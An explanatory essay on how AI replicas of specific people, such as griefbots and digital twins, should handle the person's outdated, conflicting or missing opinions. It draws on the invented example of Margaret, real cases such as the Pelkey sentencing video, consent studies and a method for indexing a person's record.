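# How an AI Standing In for a Specific Person Should Handle Outdated or Inconsistent Views

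## Personal replicas and why old opinions are a problem for them

A personal replica is an AI system that answers as, or on behalf of, one specific real person, living or dead, called the source person. Someone builds the replica from the record, which is the collection of writings, messages, notes and recordings used as its source material. The operator, which may be a company, a relative or some other party, runs the replica and decides how it answers. Researchers also use the terms griefbots, deadbots and generative ghosts for replicas of dead people, and digital twins or generative clones for replicas of living people.

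Most replicas on the market serve bereaved families. According to The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife*, the journal *Nature* counted more than half a dozen platforms that offer such replicas ready-made, and developers report millions of users. Museums run replicas of people who lived through historical events. Replicas may also be useful to living people. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a hypothetical busy professional whose clone answers her low-priority email in her own style.

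A record that covers several decades contains opinions from every stage of a person's life, including some the person gave up long before the record ends. A living woman who is asked about nuclear power will give her present view, but her replica's answer depends on which passages the software finds and how it uses them.

Margaret, an invented example, was a teacher who died in 2021, and her family has kept her papers. Her grandchildren want to ask a replica of her about three subjects. The papers contain the following on those subjects.

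| Year | Subject | What Margaret wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Nuclear power | Against it |
| 2005 | Phones in classrooms | Against them |
| 2014 | Nuclear power | In favour of it |
| 2017 | Nuclear power | In favour of it |
| None | AI tutors | Nothing |

### How people build replicas

The most cautious method is playback, in which the software searches the record for a passage that fits the question and shows it unaltered. This search is a form of retrieval, a term that also covers systems that pass the retrieved text to a language model to use in writing an answer.

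Fredbot is a chatbot that replies only with sentences Fredric Kurzweil wrote. Kurzweil, a conductor and music professor born in Vienna, died in New York in 1970 and left behind letters, lectures, journals and notes. His son, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, kept them in storage for almost fifty years. In 2018, Ray and his daughter Amy digitised the writing and built Fredbot from it. In the essay *Chatbots of the dead*, Amy Kurzweil and her co-author Story call such a bot selective, in contrast to a generative bot, which produces new sentences resembling the person's own. Only the immediate family could use Fredbot.

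HereAfter AI sells the public an app that plays back a person's recorded answers. An automated interviewer asks customers about their childhood, work and relationships, and relatives can later put questions to the app and hear the replies. HereAfter AI lists plans starting at $3.99. StoryFile does the same with video. For one museum installation, a Kansas City great-grandmother named Sonia answered more than 400 questions about her early years in Poland, the war and her later life. StoryFile indexed each answer, and a visitor's question brings up the closest match. CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief* reported that the company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024, owing about $4.5 million. StoryFile (2025) announced that a new owner had bought its assets, and the company now works largely with museums and other institutions. In March 2026 it showed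 an interactive interview with the actor George Takei about his childhood in American wartime incarceration camps.

Playback guarantees that the words are genuine, but not that the person still meant them. A search for the closest match favours the passage that best fits the question, and Margaret's 1989 text may fit a grandchild's question better than her 2017 text simply because of its phrasing. The risk is larger for Fredbot than for HereAfter AI or StoryFile, because Fred's papers accumulated over decades, while an interview records someone at one period of life. The opinions in an interview are more likely to agree with one another, though they will all become dated.

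Prompting, by contrast, produces new text. The operator tells a general language model, the host model, whom to imitate. The instructions contain a profile of the source person and, in fuller versions, passages retrieved from the record. All of this goes into the context window, the text the model reads before it answers. The host model stays unchanged, and its own opinions and habits carry over.

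Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, tried a simple version of this with 16 bereaved people. Each participant described their relationship with a dead relative or friend, and that person's personality and manner of speaking. A researcher gave the description to GPT-4, told it to answer as that person or to talk about them, and pasted the lightly edited replies into a Zoom chat. The model had no letters or diaries to draw on. One participant received the line "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered afterwards where it had come from. GPT-4 most likely added it to fill out a thin description, and would presumably supply a missing opinion just as readily.

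Project December is a commercial counterpart. Customers fill out a questionnaire about a person's traits, then have a text conversation with the simulated character. A conversation cost $10 in 2024, according to CBS News. CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, a 2026 account of the Manning study, lists Project December among the platforms now in use.

If the operator puts all three of Margaret's nuclear passages in the context window with their dates, the host model can report that she changed her mind. If the dates are missing, it has to choose one of her views or blend them.

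Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the source person's text. An early relative of the method is the bot that Eugenia Kuyda built in 2016 by training a neural network on the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in a traffic accident. The first version chose replies from his existing messages, like Fredbot, and later versions generated new replies in his voice. Kuyda released the bot on social media and app stores, and Mazurenko's friends and family had mixed reactions. This kind of training spreads the messages across the model's numerical weights, so an operator who hears a surprising opinion from the bot generally can't trace it to one message and check the date.

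A product's label is a poor guide to where its opinions come from. Kurzweil and Story point out that prompted and trained systems can each quote the person, compose new lines, or do some of both. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) places the industry on a spectrum, with HereAfter AI and StoryFile at one end, where the software retrieves what someone really said, and Project December at the other, where a model writes new lines. StoryFile has since moved towards the middle. Under the rules in its *Digital Recreations*, the system uses a recorded answer if one exists. Otherwise, it can generate a spoken reply from material that a curator has approved, so a visitor could hear the person's own opinion and a model's composition within the same minute.

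### Who made it, when it stops and how it speaks

Morris and Brubaker, of Google DeepMind and the University of Colorado Boulder, describe seven design choices for replicas of the dead, three of which are directly relevant to opinions.

The first item in their list is provenance, meaning who created or authorised the replica. A first-party replica is made by the source person. A third-party replica is made by someone else, with or without permission, and what that maker may do depends on the rules of consent. People who build their own replicas can say which of their views still stand. Michael Bommer, a German entrepreneur with terminal cancer, spent two months in 2024 building one with the company Eternos, whose customers can train their replicas by answering questions about their lives and political views. A third-party maker has to work out the person's views from the record or supply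 them. After Chris Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona, his family had an AI rendering of him address the defendant in court, and the avatar declared a belief in forgiveness. Kozlovski and colleagues note that Pelkey's sister had reportedly written the script, so the avatar was presenting her judgement of what he would have wanted to tell the court, in his likeness and in the first person.

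The cutoff date is the date after which a replica takes in nothing new. A static replica stays as the person was then, while an evolving one keeps changing. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a dead child, whose replica might remain a small child forever or might "age" along with the family. They also separate changes in the simulated character from new information, whether about the person, such as papers that turn up later, or about the world. An operator could thus keep Margaret's character as it was in 2021 and still give the replica information about AI tutors. As early as 2013, a now-defunct service called LivesOn promised to keep tweeting about the latest headlines in a dead user's style, though every such tweet would have been a guess. Maintaining an evolving replica is a separate problem, but choosing one already commits the operator to opinions that the source person never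 expressed.

The third choice is whether the replica speaks as the person or about the person. Morris and Brubaker call these reincarnation and representation, and they list present or past tense as one of the signals that distinguish them. Tense is especially important for old opinions. A replica that says "I am against nuclear power" presents Margaret's 1989 view as current, which is false for her last years. If it says "In 1989 Margaret wrote against nuclear power" instead, the statement is true whatever she thought later.

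Users seem to prefer the riskier form, the first person. Most participants in the study by Manning and colleagues did, though one chose the third person because it "felt less like impersonating". Several began addressing the third-person narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. So a mourner can still hear a carefully worded, true sentence as the dead person's voice. Participants also cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man stopped believing in the simulation of his stepfather after one greeting his stepfather would never have used. The study was small, each conversation lasted about twenty minutes, and the researchers were not testing opinions. Still, it suggests that relatives would notice a wrong pet name much faster than a view the person had abandoned, if the view was expressed in familiar phrases.

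### Four kinds of trouble

Margaret opposed nuclear power in 1989 but wrote in favor of it in 2014 and again in 2017. The most natural reading is that she changed her mind, so a replica that presents the 1989 view as hers misrepresents what she believed later, even if it quotes her exactly.

Two views conflict when the source person appears to have held both at around the same time. Margaret's record has no clear case, but without the dates, her three nuclear passages would look like plain self-contradiction. Real conflicts often arise because people present themselves differently to different audiences. Kurzweil and Story observe that a grandfather's cover letters and family letters are in different voices, and that most people write differently on social media than in text messages. A builder who combines all of this material has to reconcile the voices somehow, and the result may be close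 to accidental. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, warns in NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine* that merging data from several sources can be "very arbitrary", and that the same process run a day later might give an entirely different result.

The 2005 passage on phones rests on outdated facts. Pupils then used their phones mostly for calls and text messages, and the first iPhone was two years away. Margaret never retracted the opinion, so no later document marks it as superseded. But she wouldn't necessarily have reversed it. Smartphones could have strengthened her objection, or she might have found a use for them in lessons. Her 2017 view of nuclear power is becoming outdated in the same way, because the costs and the alternatives have changed since she wrote.

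Margaret died before ChatGPT came out and left no view on AI tutors, so a playback system would have nothing to play. A host model will usually produce an answer anyway, and that answer may draw more on what teachers in general have written than on anything about Margaret. For Morris and Brubaker, part of what makes something a generative ghost is that users should be able to ask about events after the person's death and get a reply "in character". They imagine an Orthodox Jew debating with replicas of Talmudic scholars whether dietary law permits lab-grown pork.

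Kurzweil and Story would not call all of this a problem. They compare a replica to an actor who has studied a part, and they argue that no single portrayal of a person is definitive. They suggest, for example, a bot trained on the user's own childhood journals, where the outdated opinions are the reason to build it. The actor comparison works well when the user built the replica, or at least knows how it was made. It is harder to apply to a defendant listening to an avatar in court, or to Morris and Brubaker's example of a replica that helps settle a dispute over a will. Listeners in these cases may act on the replica's opinion, so they need to know whether the person held it.

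### Repeat, extrapolate or decline

A replica can respond in three ways when asked what the source person thinks. It can repeat a recorded view, one the person demonstrably expressed, with its date and setting. It can extrapolate beyond the record by estimating what the person would say or endorse now. Or it can decline to attribute any view to the person.

On nuclear power, the replica's obvious option is to repeat Margaret's view, though somebody still has to decide that her 2017 view takes precedence over her 1989 one. On phones, it could repeat her 2005 view along with its date, or extrapolate from it to smartphones. On AI tutors, it has no view of hers to repeat, so it can only guess or decline to answer.

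All of these carry some risk. Morris and Brubaker note that even accurate information can harm a dead person's reputation. Families tend to remember their dead kindly and let some things fade, and a replica that keeps repeating a grandfather's worst opinions works against that. Extrapolation carries the opposite risk, which they discuss under hallucination, that relatives will believe a plausible but false statement.

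Declining avoids both, but it may withhold what the user came for. One man in the study by Manning and colleagues told the simulation of his grandfather that he was unsure he was on the right path, and asked, "What would you tell me if you were here?" No stored passage could have answered that question. GPT-4 offered a guess in the third person, and he replied, "That sounds like him."

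## Establishing what the person agreed to

Whether a replica may repeat an old opinion or estimate a new one depends partly on what the source person allowed. Consent to a replica in general is not specific enough to settle this. Someone who records answers for HereAfter AI agrees to let her relatives hear them. That agreement does not cover a language model telling them how she would have voted ten years after her death, a possibility she may never have considered.

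These permissions differ in how much she can check. She knows what is in her recorded answers and can delete any she regrets. If she permits extrapolation, she approves a process whose results she will never read. This is more like appointing an agent than publishing a memoir, and people usually tell their agents what they may not do.

### The parts of consent

Permission has to cover the records themselves. In surveys of Facebook users in Japan, the United States and France, an average of half wanted their information deleted after they died, and only about a quarter wanted it to become a digital memorial. So an operator can't assume that people who left papers or posts behind wanted anyone to use them. The choice of records also shapes the replica's opinions. If Margaret's family scanned only a box of papers that ended in 1995, her replica would keep opposing nuclear power.

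Which topics a person agreed to and which audiences they agreed to are separate questions. Margaret might welcome questions about teaching but refuse any about her marriage. She might also enjoy having her grandchildren guess at her views over dinner, but hate to have a local newspaper print the same guess as her opinion.

The person can set conditions on extrapolation, such as allowing it only on some topics, only for family, or only if the replica labels the result as a guess.

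Somebody also has to be able to correct the replica. While the person it represents is alive, she can read what it tells people and object. After her death, someone else has to do this, and anyone who can correct the replica's opinions can also insert new ones. A sensible limit is that the corrector may remove a statement for any reason but may add one only by citing something in the record.

Finally, the permission needs an end, either a date or an event. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) recommends that companies have a dignified procedure for retiring replicas, mainly for the sake of the people who use them. Another reason to end the permission is that every year after the cutoff date adds questions the person never considered.

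Margaret could have covered all of this on one page:

> My family may make a computer program that answers questions from my papers. It may use my letters, articles and teaching notes, but not my diaries. It may answer questions about schools, energy and our family history. It must not discuss my marriage or tell anybody how to vote. Only my children and grandchildren may use it. If anyone else wants to know what I thought, show them what I wrote. Where I changed my mind, the program must give my latest view and say that I once thought otherwise. It must always give the year. If my grandchildren ask about something I never wrote about, the program may guess, but it must call the answer a guess and say "she might have thought", never "I think". My daughter Ruth may take out anything she believes is wrong. She may add an opinion only if she can show where I wrote it. Switch the program off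 ten years after I die, or sooner if Ruth asks.

Under these terms, a grandchild who asks about nuclear power hears Margaret's 2017 view and is also told about her 1989 one. When the AI gives her opinion on phones, it says that the opinion dates from 2005. If the grandchild asks about AI tutors, the AI offers a guess, labelled as one and phrased in the third person. A journalist who asks the same question gets no answer, because Margaret wrote nothing on the subject that the AI could show.

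Margaret didn't plan for Ruth's death or consider whether a "latest view" still counts when the facts behind it are out of date. If she wrote the page in 2019, she had clumsy programs in mind and could hardly have imagined fluent conversation in a copy of her voice. Her permission would then rest on outdated facts, like her opinion on phones. An operator should read it narrowly where the technology does things she couldn't have imagined. A living person can avoid this problem by renewing the permission every few years.

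### What people want

Few people leave anything like Margaret's page, so operators have to rely on what people generally want. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* describes an experiment by Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University. Iwasaki asked American adults to imagine a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident, and whose friends consider ordering a digital version of her from a company. Respondents rated how socially acceptable this would be on a five-point scale, first without knowing her wishes, and again after being told, at random, either that she had consented or that she had refused.

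Among those who learned that she had consented, 58% found the replica acceptable, compared with 3% of those who learned that she had refused. The average ratings differed by about two points on the five-point scale.

Iwasaki also asked some questions outside the experiment:

| Situation | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| The woman's wishes are unknown | 11.3% |
| Her wishes are unknown, but her parents agree | 27% |
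| The respondent, in her place, would agree | 28% |
| The respondent, as her parent, would agree | 17% |

Fifty-nine percent of respondents opposed their own digital resurrection. Iwasaki tentatively concludes that the law should forbid replicas of the dead unless the person opted in.

The gap between consent and refusal is too large to be explained by wording. But the experiment had no group for whom the woman's wishes stayed unknown throughout, so it can't show how much consent raises acceptance compared with not knowing her wishes. The case is also extreme, and respondents might think differently about a grandmother who spent her last years recording stories. Iwasaki asked only about making a replica, and some of the 58% might well have objected if the friends had then asked it about abortion. A 2025 survey of 1,000 people in Japan offers slight support for this. It found that 30 to 40%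 were receptive to AI-generated images and videos of the dead, and fewer accepted interactive uses such as chat.

The closest evidence on how much freedom people would give whoever interprets their instructions comes from medicine. An advance directive is a document in which a patient states what treatment she wants if she later can't decide for herself. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, interviewed 150 dialysis patients. They asked each patient whether she would want dialysis continued or stopped if she developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. Then they asked how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override that answer if doing so were in her best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

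Any single default, whether strict obedience or free interpretation, would therefore disappoint many of these patients, since 42% wanted to grant a lot of leeway or complete leeway and the other 58% wanted to grant less. The practical lesson for replicas is to ask each person how literally to take her instructions. Margaret, for example, let the program guess for some listeners and not for others.

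The percentages probably don't carry over to replicas. A patient with dementia can still suffer physically, which gives her a strong reason to let someone overrule an old instruction. Margaret has no comparable stake in what her replica tells people about AI tutors. If anything, people might be stricter about holding replicas to old instructions, though nobody seems to have studied this.

Patients tend to trust their families. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91% of patients wanted to include relatives in future discussions of their care, while 36% wanted to include physicians. Half had already discussed their end-of-life preferences with relatives, and only 6% had done so with physicians. The patients were also most comfortable with laws that let families decide for patients who became incapacitated. This trust rests partly on actual conversations,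 and a relative who writes opinions for a replica may never have discussed those subjects with the person.

### Christopher Pelkey and the Arizona court

Pelkey's case shows how much influence a relative's confident guess can have. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021, and a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. For the sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, collected 48 statements from people who had known him, including a schoolteacher and soldiers he had served with. *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) reports that she then got stuck writing her own statement. She didn't forgive Horcasitas and didn't want to pretend otherwise, but she could hear her brother's voice in her head, forgiving him.

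Wales relied on her closeness to Pelkey and what she knew of his character. She told Kim that his mantra had been to love God and love others. Her husband and a business partner used AI to create the face and voice in the video. They built it in a few days from a clip of about four and a half minutes, a funeral photograph and a script by Wales, who supplied every opinion in it.

The avatar appeared last, after ten people had spoken, and introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, then continued, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives ..." People who knew Pelkey could confirm or dispute "I always have", but "I still do" attributes a present belief to a man who had been dead for more than three years.

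Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video. In one remark that Kim quotes, he seemed to remember who had written it, telling the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it". But he also called the video genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas, in remarks that Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) takes from the appeal ruling. Lang imposed ten and a half years, the most the law allowed on the facts the state had alleged. Prosecutors had asked for nine, and the defence for seven.

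Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the likeness gave the words undue authority. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the victims replied that the video clearly credited Pelkey's sister, Wales, and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing hearings. The state also argued that the words were reliable because Wales had been close to Pelkey and the script was consistent with a statement he had written himself, which his brother read out in court.

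On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. The three judges described Pelkey's thoughts in the video as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They said the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what his family believed he would have said and his own opinions. Because the avatar called itself a true representation of Pelkey, they added, "No disclaimer could cure that error." They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarises the ruling as faulting the video for presenting the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him.

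The judges conceded that they couldn't say precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it "played a role". Lang had remarked that he didn't hear Pelkey asking for the maximum, and then imposed it, which is not what an appeal to forgiveness would normally produce. Wales disputes the court's emphasis on the video. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned it once, but the excerpts in the ruling contain several references to it.

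Her account of the script has also changed, or at least become more exact. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard event in October 2026 at which Wales said she had deliberately stopped short of having the avatar forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have done so. In 2025 she had told Kim that she could hear him forgiving the man. The script fits the later account, since the avatar professes a general belief in forgiveness but never forgives Horcasitas by name. The judge nevertheless took it as forgiveness of Horcasitas. Even an author who scripts only what she is sure of can't control what listeners infer when the words come from an avatar of her brother.

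So Wales wrote the opinion, drawing on real knowledge of her brother. She wanted the maximum sentence but left that out of the script, so she did not simply attribute her own wishes to him. Horcasitas will be sentenced again, on a date not yet set, and Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words aloud herself: "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will." The judge would then hear a sister giving her belief about her brother and could weigh it as such.

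Pelkey's consent probably would not have made the video acceptable to the court. The court was protecting Horcasitas, and Pelkey's signed permission would not have turned his sister's belief into his own statement. When someone's liberty is at stake, the source person's consent settles only what is fair to the source person.

### Joaquin Oliver and gun control

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents became campaigners for gun reform. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) reports that they created an AI version of him to speak to journalists and members of Congress. The former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta published an interview with it in August 2025, on what would have been Joaquin's twenty-fifth birthday. When Acosta asked for a solution to gun violence, the avatar recommended stronger gun laws,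 mental health support and community engagement.

Authorship is harder to establish here than in Pelkey's case, where one person wrote a script and said so. The avatar answered an interviewer's questions, and its reply could have drawn on at least three sources: whatever Joaquin had written, the campaign his parents have run since his death, and the language model behind the avatar. The sources are hard to separate from the reply alone, because a general language model might give much the same list to anyone who asked about gun violence. The reply can fairly be described as an opinion that the parents sponsored and a model phrased. How much of it was Joaquin's is unknown, and viewers of the interview had no way to find out.

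His age weakens the attribution further. Even if he had written at length about guns at 17, he might have changed his mind by 25, as many people do about politics. The birthday encouraged viewers to imagine him as an adult, but all his recorded views date from his youth.

Index on Censorship observes that the technology didn't exist when Joaquin died, so he couldn't have agreed to any of this. The same article mentions a deepfake of the Tamil Tigers founder's long-dead daughter urging Tamils to fight for freedom. Neuroscience News' *AI Rebirth* describes an analysis of more than 50 digital resurrections in which researchers call this use of the dead "spectral labor", meaning that the dead work for other people's emotional, political or commercial ends.

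In the parents' defence, they were open about using AI, and no one faced prison because of the interview. They also have every right to campaign in their son's memory. But they could have made the same argument in their own names, and using the avatar gave the impression that Joaquin agreed with them.

### Who can give permission

Both families acted without the dead person's agreement, and writers on the subject disagree about how much that matters.

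Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want consent from both the person whose data goes into the replica and the people who will talk to it. *Governing Ghostbots* (2023), by the legal scholars Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, also argues that the person's wishes should be binding, but it would allow a replica unless the person had objected. Most people leave no instructions, so the first approach would rule out replicas of them and the second would allow them. Iwasaki's figures support the stricter default, as only 28% of respondents would have agreed in the dead woman's place.

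Separating permission to quote a person from permission to attribute new views to them answers most of the objection that strict consent would forbid almost every replica of someone who died before about 2020, including Fredbot. Fredbot only quotes Fred Kurzweil to his own family, so it attributes nothing new to him, and the family could reasonably authorise that on his behalf. Having Fred comment on streaming music would attribute new views to him, so the family's permission might not be enough.

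Others would also let relatives authorise extrapolation, because relatives usually know the person best, they have always spoken for their dead in eulogies, and medicine already relies on them. But however sure a relative is of what someone would have said, "Nobody is ever completely predictable," as Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist who spoke alongside Wales, pointed out. Relatives can also disagree with one another or want something from the audience, and Wales told Gault that she meant to sway the judge. The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, too. Doctors turn to relatives because treatment can't wait and somebody must choose, and the relatives are supposed to apply substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. Nobody has to announce a dead teenager's position on gun control, and when no answer is needed, the operator can leave the question unanswered.

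A more radical position is that the dead can't be harmed, so their permission isn't needed. The argument, which goes back to Epicurus, is that harm has to happen to somebody and a dead person no longer exists. The philosopher George Pitcher replied in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the person as she was while alive. On this view, if Margaret cared during her life about being known as someone who could change her mind, a replica that tells her former pupils she opposed nuclear power harms her by defeating that interest. Harbinja and her colleagues similarly ask about harm to the "antemortem persona", the person as she was before death.

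Pitcher's reply awkwardly implies that Margaret was worse off in 2017 because of something her grandchildren would do years later. Pitcher accepted this but denied that it involves backward causation. The later event only makes it true that her interest was going to fail, much as a later defeat makes it true that a general was already fighting his last campaign. Some readers will find this a fair account of posthumous harm, while others will think the implication shows that the account contains a mistake.

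An operator doesn't have to settle whether the dead can be harmed, because false attribution can also harm the living. The judge sentenced Horcasitas partly on the basis of words his victim never spoke. A grandchild who learns that a language model invented Margaret's view of AI tutors may stop trusting the genuine passages too. So even someone who agrees with Epicurus has reason to keep invented opinions separate from recorded ones.

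Together, these arguments support a graded rule. Relatives may authorise the AI to repeat the person's recorded views, with dates, to an audience the person would have expected. The AI needs the person's own permission to extrapolate in their voice, especially for strangers. Without that permission, a relative can still offer a guess as her own.

### What the law covers

The law mostly protects faces, voices and names, and little of it covers opinions. *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife*, which draws on 69 interviews, concludes that current regulations don't extend to interactive re-creations of the dead. Most interviewees wanted some form of governance but agreed on little about what it should look like. The legal scholar Leah Plunkett called the area "deeply unsettled terrain" at the Harvard event that O'Grady describes.

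California amended its Civil Code in 2024 to require the heirs' consent for certain digital replicas of dead people in films, recordings and similar works. The rule applies to realistic copies of the voice or appearance of people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died. It probably wouldn't cover a schoolteacher like Margaret, or a text chatbot that argues in her style. New York's Civil Rights Law specifically restricts digital replicas of deceased performers. Neither law requires that the person held the opinions the replica expresses.

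The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure when a video or voice recording is a deepfake. Pelkey's avatar opened with such a disclosure, but the Arizona judges found that it didn't fix any of the problems with the avatar.

China comes closer to protecting a dead person's views. Article 994 of its Civil Code lets a spouse, children or parents sue over injury to a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour or privacy. An invented opinion that disgraced the person could plausibly count as an injury to reputation, but a respectable one, such as a mild endorsement of AI tutors, probably would not. The right to sue also belongs to the close family, who in many cases run the replica.

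The Horcasitas ruling is an unusually direct judicial statement on invented opinions, but its reach is narrow. It binds only Arizona courts and concerns criminal sentencing, and the judges noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim. It does not restrict a family that commissions the same kind of video for a funeral.

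## Sorting the record into changed minds, contradictions and outdated facts

In her page of instructions, Margaret tells the program to give her latest view and mention any earlier one. Before a replica can do that, somebody has to decide which statement in her papers is her latest view and whether she gave up the older ones. Dates alone aren't enough to decide this. People often contradict themselves without changing their minds, so one letter that disagrees with the rest is weak evidence that she changed hers.

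### Building an index

The first step is to date each statement by when the person wrote or said it, which isn't always the date on the file. A scan carries the date it was scanned, and a reprinted article may be twenty years older than the magazine it appears in. If a letter has no date, the operator can record a range ("after 2008, because she mentions retiring") and should leave it as a range.

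The next things to consider are the audience and the purpose, which affect even a person's style. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modelled the writing of 40,000 authors and found that a single style was the best fit for only 21% of them. The rest had two or more, and on Reddit and mailing lists people's writing also drifted sharply within two years. The study measured style, not opinion, but it is a reason not to throw out a passage just because it "doesn't sound like her".

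Then the operator groups the statements by exact claim. "Nuclear power" is too broad a heading. If Margaret objected in 1989 to a plant near her town and argued in 2014 for keeping old plants open, she could have held both views on the same day. Suppose instead that all three of her nuclear passages answer one question, whether the country should build more plants. With some invented details filled in, her index might look like this:

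| Year | Document and readers | Exact claim | Reason she gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Letter to the local newspaper | The country should build no more nuclear plants | Chernobyl, and the waste |
| 2005 | Memo to fellow teachers | Pupils should not have phones in class | They text each other |
| 2014 | Letter to a friend | The country should build more nuclear plants | Coal kills more people |
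| 2017 | Article in a retired teachers' newsletter | The country should build more nuclear plants | Climate change |

A language model can do much of the grouping, but it may mistake ordinary mixtures of opinion for contradictions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models answer survey questions as Americans described only by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real respondents. A model with this tendency might flag Margaret for supporting nuclear power while distrusting big energy companies, though a person can hold both views.

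After grouping, the operator looks for explicit retractions, such as "I was wrong about nuclear power" or "I used to think otherwise". These are the most useful sentences in the record because each shows both that the person held the old view and that she dropped it. The operator marks partial retractions ("I'm less sure than I was") separately. Retractions that a relative remembers also get their own mark, because they are evidence about the person but not statements by her.

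Conflicts without a retraction need an explanation, and there are four main candidates.

| Explanation | What the record tends to contain | How to file it |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Statements before some date point one way and statements after it point the other, whoever the reader was | The later view as her last, the earlier one kept with its dates |
| Difference of setting | The split follows the audience and not the date | Both, each with its audience |
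| Slip | One stray remark among several that agree, often brief or offhand | Kept, but not presented as her view |
| Ambivalence | Statements go back and forth, with reasons on both sides | Undecided, with both sets of reasons |

Some conflicts will fit two rows equally well. The operator can file those as unresolved, which is more honest than picking a row to keep the index tidy.

Outdated facts need a separate label because a search for contradictions would miss a statement like Margaret's phone memo, which nothing else in her papers contradicts. The operator has to identify the assumptions behind each statement and check whether they still hold.

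The column for reasons helps with both problems. Margaret wrote her 1989 letter three years after the Chernobyl accident, and she wrote in 2014 with coal in mind. She may have wanted the least harmful source of electricity all along and revised only her estimate of which one that was. If so, her values stayed the same, and an operator who copied out only "against" and "in favour" would have missed that.

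### When the latest statement should lose

The AI can reasonably default to a person's latest statement if she changed her mind, but not if that statement was insincere, offhand or an answer to a different question.

Illness is the most delicate case. A sudden reversal in a late letter may be a symptom if the person wrote it under heavy medication, in a deep depression or with advancing dementia. But sick people also reconsider things, sometimes more seriously than they had time to before, so a diagnosis alone shouldn't disqualify a statement. If the person gave reasons for the new view or returned to it on several days, the operator has grounds to treat it as her own.

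Under pressure, people can clearly state things they don't believe. In 1633 the Inquisition made Galileo renounce his view that the Earth moves, so a replica of him that always went by his latest statement would tell visitors that the Earth stands still. Ordinary records contain milder cases. For example, a teacher might sign a staff letter praising the school's new tablets only because the head is collecting signatures.

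Software that matches words may miss the tone of a joke. If Margaret texted her son in 2019, "Fine, they can put a reactor in my garden", a search would return what looks like a late endorsement of nuclear power, short and easy to quote. In another mood, she could have made a similar joke against it. In either case, the operator should mark the text as a joke and give it little or no weight.

Private remarks are harder to rank against public ones. People may be more candid in private, but they also vent, or agree with a friend to keep the peace. A public article may be more guarded and still contain the position the person was willing to defend. Repetition helps show which remark the person stood by, and so may conduct, such as a donation or a vote at a union meeting. Margaret excluded her diaries from the replica, so an operator who obeys her might treat an opinion as settled when she privately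 doubted it, but she was entitled to take that risk.

When the latest statement fails on one of these grounds, the operator can go back to the most recent one that doesn't.

### How often people reverse themselves

It is easier to tell a slip from a real change if we know how often people give a different answer when little has happened in between. Bang and colleagues took some of their data from an earlier survey of 622 Americans recruited online, who answered 14 political questions on a seven-point scale. Most of them answered the same questions again ten days later, and 8.1% of the second answers fell on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the first. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that some of those people had presumably changed their minds, so 8.1% is an upper limit on how often answers crossed the midpoint without a real change of view.

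How often people contradict themselves depends heavily on the question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the order shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 12 to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

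Carelessness doesn't explain these reversals well. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. On the divisive pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it. Reversals were also more common when a participant's other choices implied that she rated the two patients almost equally. So a stray remark from Margaret on a question she found difficult is weak evidence of anything, while a reversal on something she felt strongly about deserves a closer look.

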